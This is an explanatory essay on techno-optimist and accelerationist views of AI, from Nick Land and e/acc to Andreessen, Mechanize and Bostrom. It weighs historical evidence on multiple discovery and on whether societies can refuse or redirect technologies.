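# Techno-optimism and accelerationism in AI: the view that progress follows a fixed path to a better world

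## What the view says and who holds it

Techno-optimism is the belief that technology is the main cause of human improvement and will remain so. Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological and economic change. In arguments about artificial intelligence the two often come joined to a further idea, that the arrival of advanced AI is already settled and that people can only hurry it or hold it up. The combination is the predestined-path view, and it consists of three claims:

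- The path is fixed. Physics, economics or evolution has already determined that humanity will build advanced AI, whatever anyone now decides.
- The destination is good. The world at the end of the path is far better than the present one.
- Delay is costly. Each year of waiting forgoes benefits, including lives that better medicine would have saved, so people should hurry.

"Advanced AI" here usually means either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, or superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Those who want to go slower tend to worry about misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims its makers or users did not intend. They fear that a misaligned superintelligence would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's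 prospects.

None of the three claims follows from the others. A person can think AI is inevitable and expect it to end in disaster, or expect great benefits from it and think people could still refuse it. The claims about the path and about delay are also in slight tension, because urging people to hurry would be pointless if nothing anyone did could change when AI arrives. Anyone who holds both has to mean that the technologies and their rough order are fixed but the dates are not. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take this position in *The future of AI is already written*, where they write that bans and barriers can postpone a powerful technology but cannot prevent it permanently.

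### Holding one claim without the others

The claim that progress follows a fixed path is a special case of technological determinism, the thesis that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society whatever people choose. Determinists need not expect the result to be good. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, collects some examples. The AI researcher Rich Sutton considers intelligent machines inevitable in the near term and adds that they could displace people rather quickly. He is calmer about this than most because he regards the machines as humanity's offspring. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics forbid them. He guessed that humans would either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away, or find a way to merge with it successfully.

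Some people share the accelerationists' belief in a fixed path but conclude that AI development should be slow. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, describes people in the AI safety camp who are sure that AGI is coming and therefore want developers to build it slowly enough that it turns out to be beneficial.

A techno-optimist need not be a determinist. Someone can think that most of the good in history has come from technology and also that a society can throw the benefits away. Accelerationism does not require optimism, and its original form was not optimistic.

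### Nick Land and the first accelerationists

Accelerationism has its philosophical roots on the left. In 1972 the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari argued that the revolutionary course was to push the movement of the world market further rather than withdraw from it. The English philosopher Nick Land took up the idea at the University of Warwick in the 1990s but dropped its hope for human liberation. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* recounts his talk "Meltdown", in which he described an Earth captured by a "technocapital singularity". Epoch Magazine explains the phrase as the point at which markets, intelligence and machinery become so tightly integrated that capitalism runs autonomously, with no human purpose behind it. Land's best-known line, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", dates from 1994, according to d’Ancona's *Nick Land,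 the dark magus of AI*.

Land set out the reasoning more plainly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct any drift from a set temperature. Land describes modern capitalism as a positive feedback loop, in which commerce and industry stimulate each other and the circuit gains speed and independence with every turn. In this account, humanity is the "temporary host" of the process and has no control over it. Land also argues that the process keeps shortening the time available for deliberation, so by the time a public debate about acceleration begins, institutions are already too slow to act on its conclusions.

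Land's view is a strong version of the fixed-path claim, without the other two claims. The process has no goal beyond its own growth, and Land calls it "inherently nihilistic". He says the only way forward is further into the process, but he never gives harm from delay as a reason. The philosopher Vincent Lê, whom Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) quotes at length, writes that Land finds the prospect of a world without people joyous, and that he is committed to knowing reality, however inhuman, rather than to bettering humanity.

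Other writers wanted to keep accelerating technology but direct it toward different ends. In 2013, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left accelerationism that would turn automation against capitalism. Land dismissed the project, arguing that anything able to feed acceleration consistently is capital by definition. That reply is weak because it uses a definition to settle the point in dispute, which is whether people can steer technology.

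White supremacists also use "accelerationism" for violent attempts to hasten social collapse. Bohrer (2022), in *The Speed of Crisis*, traces this usage to Warwick and argues that its beginnings were already present in the early theory's deterministic philosophy of history and its acceptance of sacrificing people to that history. Lê thinks the far right has distorted Land's ideas, since Land has no interest in restoring traditions or preserving any human population. The AI accelerationists discussed below are a separate group.

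### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 and bases its case for faster AI on thermodynamics, evolution and markets. Its best-known founder, who posted under the name Beff Jezos, announced the movement in a tweet that May. He admitted to The New Atlantis, for its article *Tech Strikes Back*, that the tweet was partly a joke. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and is the source of much of the concern about existential risk from AI.

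In July, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord (2022) published the doctrine as a list of propositions in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They hold that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use more energy, that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive forms of this tendency, and that people should help it along rather than resist it. They say the movement follows the "will of the universe", and they credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They also state that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and that intelligence will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars.

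It is unclear how many supporters believed all this. The essay from the Foundation for American Innovation observes that for most of them, e/acc amounted to a declaration of techno-optimism, with AI as a tool in human hands. In the founding text, by contrast, human preferences already serve a larger economic organism. The essay accepts much of the underlying physics but rejects the conclusion, because even if civilisation must pass into some new state, physics does not determine which one, and some would be far better for humans than others.

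The movement gained an opponent and an audience in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Over a thousand people signed at first, many of them AI technologists. Effective accelerationists found it strange that engineers would want restraints on their own work. The New Atlantis reports that the movement's backers came to include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Beff Jezos and Bayeslord said repeatedly that they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare and objected only to letting fear guide it.

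In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and the founder of Extropic, an AI hardware startup. Fortune's report on the episode (2023) quoted the columnist Ezra Klein's objection that contempt for much of society will turn people against the politics of growth, and so slow down the future that accelerationists want.

Verdon said in a 2026 interview on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, that he used the persona because social media rewarded extreme opinions. He said he chose the position furthest from the prevailing worry about AI to create a rival camp. His slogans are therefore a poor guide to the details of his views, and the longer texts deserve more weight.

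### The manifesto and the Mechanize essay

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, is the most widely read statement of techno-optimism. Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the investment firm a16z, considers growth the source of everything good. He argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but that only technology can sustain it, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He thinks free markets are the best way to direct technology, because knowledge about what people want is scattered among buyers and sellers and no central planner can collect it. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that the other 98% goes to society.

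Andreessen, borrowing from Land, calls technology and markets together the techno-capital machine. Cheaper goods leave people with money for new wants, entrepreneurs meet those wants with new products, and prices fall again. Andreessen defines accelerationism as deliberately driving technological development to keep this spiral going. He holds that AI matters more than other technologies because it is a general problem solver, and that people will die if it is slowed down. Land described the machine as using humanity as a host, whereas Andreessen says it "works for us". In his manifesto, he supports this claim with the historical record of rising living standards but does not address Land's argument for the opposite.

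Andreessen denies that the programme is utopian or political. David Meyer disputed both denials the next day in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023). Meyer is plainly right about the politics, since the manifesto lists central planning, statism and the precautionary principle among its enemies. The charge of utopianism is less clear-cut. Andreessen promises gradual improvement by imperfect people, but he also foresees goods as cheap as pencils and a population of 50 billion or more.

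The manifesto does not claim that progress follows a fixed path. It closes with the physicist David Deutsch's statement that the future is "open, not predetermined", which is why Deutsch thinks people have a duty to fight for a better one. The rest of the text is consistent with this. Andreessen complains that the United States never built the thousand nuclear plants that President Nixon proposed in 1973, and he fears that the same ideas will stop nuclear fusion. He would have much less reason to be angry if he believed that useful technologies arrive regardless of what people do.

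Two years later Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil added the missing claim, that civilisation's course is set "to a first approximation". They founded Mechanize, a startup that builds environments for training and testing AI models and whose customers include leading AI laboratories. In their essay of 6 October 2025, they compare humanity to a stream that obstacles may slow but that still reaches the valley floor. They base their argument on the history of simultaneous inventions and the failure of past bans. They think this course leads to full automation, in which machines can do virtually every job that people now do, because machines that replace workers will outcompete tools that only assist them. They expect the benefits, including cures that would greatly lengthen billions of lives, to far exceed the costs, and they want to hasten full automation.

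Of the texts discussed here, this one comes closest to the full view that progress follows a fixed path to a better world. It is also a recruiting document that ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at the company. Its authors earn their living from the outcome they call inevitable, though that does not make their argument wrong.

### Where the leading figures stood in 2026

Andreessen's firm was still promoting the manifesto on 1 January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation in which the two discuss it. Land, whom the manifesto lists among its "patron saints", had become a subject of magazine profiles and television discussion. When the interviewer for Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* asked about his influence in the technology industry, he replied that he had "no idea"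 and was not in regular contact with anyone there.

In April a16z posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin argues for defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, the proposal to speed up protective and decentralising technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

On Manifold, Verdon called progress "inevitable" and said that people cannot stop it. He also said that the world is "way more steerable than you think", and he described a future in which a world government stops progress and an asteroid later destroys the stagnant civilisation. These statements are consistent only if progress is inevitable in the long run and for life in general. A particular society can stop, but on Verdon's account others will outcompete it or a disaster will destroy it, hence his motto "accelerate or die". In government,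 he once favoured pure decentralisation but now thinks some central control is needed, though he opposes any AI regulation until people understand the technology better.

The most careful case for speed came from outside the movement, from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* examined the dangers of the technology. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The paper adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, even a considerable chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting for much longer lives, since all of these people will die under present conditions. Bostrom summarises the practical implication as moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause before full deployment.

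Bostrom does not think the future is fixed. He writes that nobody fully controls the timing of superintelligence, but he treats a permanent ban as a real possibility and counts it among the dangers of a badly designed pause. He also states that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy. When he introduced the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned that any overall judgement would have to include other important factors. The largest of those he set aside is the interests of future generations.

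| | The path is fixed | The destination is good | Delay is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes: a runaway process that people do not control | No promise of any benefit to humans | No: urges going further, but not to spare anyone harm |
| Verdon | In the long run, though single societies can stop or steer | Yes, but not necessarily for humans in their present form | Yes: those who slow down die out, and lost gains are beyond estimate |
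| Andreessen | No: the future is open | Yes, though short of utopia | Yes: slower AI costs lives |
| Barnett and colleagues | Yes, apart from the dates | Yes: benefits likely far exceed costs | Yes |
| Bostrom | No | If the AI is aligned; catastrophe is a real possibility | Yes for people now alive, with a possible pause near the end |

The people listed under "the destination is good" disagree widely about what the destination is. Andreessen expects technology to create more work for people without limit, and he rejects a universal basic income because he thinks people need to be useful. Barnett and colleagues expect machines to take over virtually all human jobs, and they welcome it. Verdon foresees modified humans, human-machine hybrids and wholly artificial minds existing side by side, and he accepts all of them. If Barnett and colleagues are right, Andreessen is wrong about what the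 future he wants to reach sooner will be like.

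## Whether inventions arrive in a fixed order

The claim that the path is fixed rests mainly on the history of earlier inventions. Barnett and colleagues write that the tech tree is "discovered, not forged". A tech tree is a picture of inventions as a network in which each becomes possible only after certain others. On their view, people explore this network but have no say in its shape. They argue from four premises:

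- Inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses, or install electric lighting before anyone could generate electricity.
- Inventions appear soon after they become possible. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.
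- Several people often make the same invention independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly first ran their jet engines a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.
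- Isolated societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for over 10,000 years. Both had irrigated and terraced fields, street grids around central plazas, currency, the concept of zero, monumental stone buildings and officials who collected taxes.

They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that humanity will therefore develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever it chooses.

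Nobody disputes that inventions depend on earlier ones, but this rules out only some orders. Telescopes need lenses, yet Europeans wore spectacles for about three centuries before anyone built a telescope. Determinists can answer that the early lenses were too poor. To support that answer, they need to establish when an invention became possible without relying on when somebody made it. Barnett and colleagues can do this for GPT-4 because they estimate the supply of computing power separately, but that is a single case, and GPT-4 needed more than computing power. The argument therefore depends mostly on evidence from simultaneous invention and isolated societies.

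### A century of lists

Multiple discovery means that two or more people independently make the same invention or finding. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly quotes the question they drew from it: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

Some entries on the list are better evidence than others. Four astronomers, including Galileo, observed sunspots in 1611, as a determinist would expect. But the list also pairs Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who worked on the same principle of hydrostatics some eighteen centuries later. Gregor Mendel's results on heredity are a mixed case. He reported them in 1865, and three botanists found them again in 1900. The rediscovery suggests that the laws of heredity were bound to be discovered, but the gap shows that a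 finding can be within reach for 35 years before anyone else makes it.

The sociologist Robert Merton turned the lists into a theory. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He noted that people had repeatedly rediscovered this idea over the centuries, and he took that as confirmation of it. He also made a bolder claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that those made by only one person are the exceptions that need explaining. Part of his case is that scientists tend to drop a project when they learn that someone else has finished it, so many would-be multiples are never recorded.

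Merton's theory supports a fixed path less strongly than it first appears to, because it makes discovery depend on researchers' attention as well as knowledge. He thought developments within a science or social needs could shift that attention. A society that stopped caring about a problem, or stopped paying people to work on it, would remove one of the conditions that make a solution inevitable.

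### How often people make the same discovery

A list of examples shows that multiple discovery happens but not how often, because its compilers did not start from a full count of discoveries. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts at such a count. One comes from structural biology, where researchers deposit each protein structure they solve in a shared database, usually before anyone else can see the structure. Hill and Stein used these deposits to identify teams that had unknowingly worked on the same protein, and found them for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Patents give a much lower figure. Until 2013 the US patent office awarded a patent to whoever had invented something first, so it had to decide who that was when two applicants claimed the same invention. It made 1,329 such rulings from 1998 to 2014, compared with about 6.3 million successful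 applications, or roughly 0.02%.

Kelly still considers multiple discovery the norm, and he thinks the strongest evidence is what scientists report about their own careers. He cites a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, in which more than 60% of scientists said that others had beaten them to a result at least once. Clancy draws a very different conclusion from the same survey, because only 1.2% of the scientists had already been beaten on their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. The figures are compatible because a career contains many projects. A scientist who runs a 2.5% risk on each of forty projects has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

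Clancy then asks what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. For most ordinary findings, then, nobody else is likely to make the discovery soon. More people pursue important ideas. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10%, the chance that it goes unfound for twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main body of human knowledge doesn't depend much on individual discoverers, but the finer detail does. He thinks the discoveries most easily lost are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards.

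Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers only inventions that Wikipedia lists as historically important, about 190 of them from 1800 to 1970. Potter searched the history of each for independent rivals and found some kind of parallel effort for 105 of them, or 55%. In 72 cases, or 38%, at least two efforts succeeded or nearly did. For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The legal scholar Mark Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writing that two or more teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's two percentages show how much such claims depend on what one counts as the same invention. He also had to judge in many cases whether the rivals were independent.

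These findings support the determinist view of AI. People have long expected AGI to matter enormously, and many well-funded teams are pursuing it, so it is among the ideas with the most backup discoverers. If one laboratory stopped, another would very probably take its place. It is less clear that the same holds for every discovery that would make AI safe or useful, since some may attract few people until their importance is obvious.

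### The inventions that nobody makes

Even a high rate of multiple discovery is compatible with a large number of missed inventions. Suppose that 1,000 inventions are possible, and that inventors between them make 1,000 discoveries, each of which lands on one of the possibilities at random. Each possible invention then has one finder on average, but some have several and others none. The number of finders closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If μ is the average number of finders, the probability that exactly k people find a given invention is:

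P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

When μ is 1, the probabilities of no finder and of exactly one finder are both e^(−1), or about 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. Inventors would therefore miss more than a third of possible inventions. A historian would see only the 63% that somebody made, find that 42% of those were multiples, and could easily conclude, mistakenly, that inventions are inevitable.

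The table gives the results for other averages.

| Average number of finders | Nobody finds it | One person finds it | Two or more find it | Multiples as a share of inventions made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

Potter's counts can be compared with the last column. If 38% of the inventions people made were multiples, the model implies that they missed about 41% of the possible ones. His broader figure of 55% implies that they missed about 24%. For people to have missed only 5%, multiples would have to make up 84% of the inventions they made. Lemley's "almost all" would meet that threshold, but Potter's figures are well below it.

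Kelly uses the Poisson distribution to argue that inventors are interchangeable and that their inventions had to happen. He reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton gathered 1,546 cases of multiple discovery and counted how many had two finders, three, four and more. The ratios between these counts fitted a Poisson distribution, which suggested that who found what was largely random. This is a reasonable argument that inventors are interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the inventions had to happen. If the number of people who find an invention depends on chance, some inventions will have no finder at all, and Simonton's lists could not include those.

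The model treats every invention as equally attractive, but people concentrate on prominent problems, so most of what they miss is probably minor. It also assumes that inventors carry on after someone else has succeeded. Many stop, as Merton said, so the record contains fewer multiples than it would if they continued, and the calculation overestimates how much people missed.

The determinist's case is also stronger over longer periods. If each invention has an average of 1 finder in a given period, 37% of inventions are missed. If people keep trying at the same rate for three times as long, the average rises to 3 and the missed share falls to 5%. The model is therefore a better objection to a fixed date or a fixed order than to the claim that an invention will arrive eventually.

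### What happens when communities lose contact

Two people can make the same discovery because the problem has only one solution, or because they had the same education and read the same books. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Merton thought such shared influences were essential, and he took multiple discovery as evidence that scientists who live far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. Shared influences should matter less when communities are cut off from one another.

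Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose work Clancy reviews, found that during the First World War the share of citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. They also found that scientists in the two camps, who had worked on similar subjects before the war, gave their papers less similar titles each year from 1914 until the fighting ended. If nature alone had determined what scientists studied, the two camps' work should have stayed much more similar.

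The Cold War lasted longer and offers rare examples of discoveries that one side missed. In Moscow, Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed areas of mathematics that Americans pursued much less. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had spent twenty years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could solve. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet researchers had done extensive work on such problems. Clancy cautions that the renewed contact did not obviously transform the quality of American mathematics, perhaps because the most important ideas had already crossed the border or both sides had found them.

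Nuclear research during the Second World War is a better case for the determinist. Kelly describes the physicist Spencer Weart's study of six teams, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union. Enmity or secrecy kept them apart, yet all six derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. The teams all started from physics published before the war and pursued the same goal. These similarities hardly weaken the parallel with AI, because today's laboratories also share a published literature and a goal.

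Archaeology provides evidence from regions that were separated for longer. The archaeologist John Troeng listed 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which the innovations appeared and found a correlation of 0.93 between the three regions, where 1 would mean identical sequences. The correlation was 0.85 when they added the Americas. Some of this order exists because certain inventions depend on earlier ones. For example, people need to sew before they can make much use of textiles. But Kelly also finds regularities that he cannot explain this way, such as pottery always coming before metalwork.

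The impressive correlations do not measure how much of the tech tree is common to all societies. Troeng chose innovations that had appeared in all three regions, which excludes anything that only one region invented. Only 22 of the 53 appear in the Americas. Over tens of thousands of years, even a coarse shared sequence from stone tools to metal will produce a high correlation, although the dates differ greatly. Kelly himself notes that West Africans made steel centuries before the Chinese.

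The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish has a similar problem. Barnett and colleagues list what the two societies had in common and leave out most of the differences. The Spanish had ocean-going ships, steel and guns, and within two years they had destroyed the Aztec state. If "roughly the same technologies" allows for that much difference, a prediction that humanity will build roughly the same AI is little help in predicting how people will live with it. The wheel is another doubtful example. Barnett and colleagues include it among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently, but Ogburn, who thought some inventions were probably inevitable, believed people had very probably invented the wheel only once.

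### Arrival, date, form and control

Someone who calls a technology inevitable could mean that it will eventually arrive, that it will arrive at a certain time, that it will take a certain form, or that certain people will control it. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the other three.

The most useful cases for judging whether discoveries would have arrived anyway are those that were in effect lost. The chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished when he died, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes how others made the same discoveries without knowing of his work. This case avoids much of the bias in ordinary lists of multiple discoveries, because Cavendish recorded his results before anyone could know whether others would rediscover them.

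In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy considers what would happen if human history ran again. He thinks technology is strongly path dependent, which Douglas Puffert's *Path Dependence* defines as the dependence of outcomes on earlier outcomes and not simply on current conditions. Clancy reasons that inventors can combine existing technologies in an enormous number of ways, that they explore these haphazardly, and that whichever option gains an early lead tends to attract further investment and improvement. But he also sees limits to path dependence. Perhaps only a small share of the possible combinations is useful, people can reach the same laws of nature by many routes, and human inventors can look ahead in a way that biological evolution cannot. Weighing many kinds of evidence, he suspects that the major technologies would appear sooner or later in any rerun, but that policy could still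 greatly influence their timing, sequence and details. Whether a society can refuse a technology outright is a separate question, to be judged from the record of past bans.

The date an invention arrives is much less certain, as Barnett and colleagues accept. In The Technium's *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, Kelly recalls seeing a working picture phone at the 1964 New York World's Fair, when everyone expected to own one soon. He was using one like it 45 years later. In *What Technology Wants*, he quotes the biographer Walter Isaacson's estimate that without Albert Einstein, physicists would have needed at least another ten years to discover relativity. Kelly finds it striking that the most famous genius of all was only a decade ahead of the inevitable. But a decade is far longer than the six-month minimum in the 2023 call for an AI pause.

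Kelly also limits his claim to an invention's general form. He thinks that the electric light bulb was inevitable but that no particular design was. At least 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, using different filaments, wiring and bases. Kelly borrows an explanation from the inventor Danny Hillis. Thousands of people may think of an invention, but perhaps one in ten gets through each stage between the idea and a working device, and usually only one person persuades the world to adopt the result. Kelly infers that an invention is more inevitable the more abstractly it is described, and that its finer details depend more on local resources, culture, money and luck.

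This matters for the claim that AI must replace workers and not merely assist them, because that claim is about the form AI will take. Barnett and colleagues defend it by arguing that a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. That is a serious economic argument, but the histories of the aluminium process and the telephone don't support it. Multiple discovery can make it likely that someone will build very capable machines, but it cannot determine whether those machines will be autonomous or pursue the aims their makers intended.

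Control over an invention is the least fixed of all. Of the six teams that derived the four-factor formula, four treated it mainly as theory, and only one of the other two built a bomb. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly tells a similar story about the transistor, which two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented two months after Bell Labs. France put its research money into nuclear power and did not modernise its telephone network, so Westinghouse saw no home market for transistors and closed the laboratory. The United States invested heavily in semiconductors. Kelly, who believes in inevitability as firmly as anyone discussed here, concludes that the particulars often matter more to people than what was inevitable. Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to bring it about. France and the United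 States made a different kind of choice about the transistor, and it affected which country built an industry on it.

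## Whether a society can refuse or redirect a technology

People do not have to build everything they know how to make. Human cloning has been feasible for about a generation, yet no country practises it, and the United States almost stopped building nuclear power plants. Barnett and colleagues raise both examples as objections to their own thesis and answer them with a test. They think a society can hold back a technology under either of two conditions:

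- Good substitutes exist. People without nuclear power can still heat their homes with coal, oil, gas or hydroelectricity at a similar cost.
- The advantage is slow to arrive. A country that cloned people would wait many decades, perhaps centuries, before cloning made it more competitive.

If neither condition holds and a technology offers a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage, Barnett and colleagues predict that governments can at most delay or regulate it. They put AI in this group because machines could in principle do any task, so a country that declined to use them would soon fall far behind.

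### The cases behind the test

Barnett and colleagues support the test with four cases: printing, industrial machinery, encryption and nuclear weapons. In the first three, the authorities wanted to keep the technology but control who used it and for what. Catholic monarchs of the 15th and 16th centuries licensed printers and censored books, but Protestantism spread anyway. Parliament banned the export of machines that Britain's own mills used, but smugglers took the designs abroad, rival industries grew up in Europe and the United States, and Parliament abandoned the ban in 1843. In the 1990s the United States government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with built-in access for the authorities. The policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

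These cases are good evidence that governments struggle to keep a useful technology from other people, but weaker evidence about societies that do not want the technology at all. They are also a selective sample. China kept the secret of silk production from spreading westward for centuries, at a time when secrets were easier to keep, although anyone who learned it could have made a fortune.

Nuclear weapons are a better test, because no conventional weapon can replace them and their military value is immediate. Five states built them within twenty years of the first explosion, yet eighty years after Hiroshima only nine had them. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden, which belonged to no military alliance, gave up its plans and signed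 the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

The treaty achieved only partial restraint. Five states kept their weapons, and they had obvious reasons to stop others from acquiring them. This history suggests that leading powers can help keep a dangerous technology out of most countries' hands, but it gives much less reason to expect those powers to go without it themselves.

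### Whether any case could fail the test

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize thesis, likens it to Calvin's doctrine of predestination and calls it unfalsifiable. Drago points out that Barnett and colleagues first write as if technologies in general appear once the conditions are right, but later claim this only for technologies with a decisive advantage. If a society forgoes a technology, they can always conclude that its advantage was not decisive.

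A determinist can explain Sweden's decision not to build a nuclear bomb by saying that American power protected Sweden even without an alliance, so Sweden had a substitute. That may well be true. But if determinists may look for a substitute or a slow payoff after they know the outcome, they will nearly always find one, and almost no society could count as a counterexample.

The test is still useful if people apply it in the right order. They would first estimate what a technology is worth to a particular government or company, how soon the benefit would arrive and what the next-best option costs. Only then would they check whether that government or company pursued it. By this standard, cloning is a fair exemption because a cloned scientist would take more than twenty years to grow up, and so is nuclear power where coal and gas are cheap. But once these cases no longer count against the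 thesis, and printing, machinery and encryption turn out to concern a different question, little evidence remains on either side.

### Valuable technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists technologies that she guesses are worth a lot of money and that people have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics. They include fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists who worked on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, they then agreed on guidelines that prohibited some experiments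 and allowed others.

Grace also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people assume, since minor obstacles can hold up a valuable technology that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans. Penicillin is good evidence that a technology can be delayed by a decade, but it isn't a case of refusal because nobody decided against it.

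AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, has looked for refusals more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, has studied three in detail: geoengineering, here meaning the release of particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet; human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly; and nuclear power. The table gives the rough estimates in the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

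| Technology | Value forgone | What held it back | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments | First proposed in 1974 |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, and governments responded | US plant cancelled in 1964; Italian referendum in 1987; German shutdown decision in 2011 |
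| Challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Ethics boards risk blame for approving a harmful trial but get little credit for a good one | US law created the boards in 1974 |

No single country has an overwhelming reason to pursue geoengineering, although it appears at first to fail the Mechanize test. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts its cost at only $1–10 billion a year, and it would work within months or years, but the benefits would be spread over the whole world and the damage from warming is not yet very high. Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who would have captured the value the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

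None of the three is therefore a clear counterexample to the test, but they do refute the cruder claim that a technology becomes unstoppable once it is valuable enough to society. They also show how restraint works. Scientists have the most influence early on. For decades an informal taboo discouraged climate scientists from studying geoengineering. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of geoengineering papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Limits on use can also slow a technology's development. Nuclear plants were becoming cheaper as engineers built more of them, until regulation and public opposition reversed the trend around 1970. With fewer plants to learn from, engineers found it harder to make the next ones cheap and safe.

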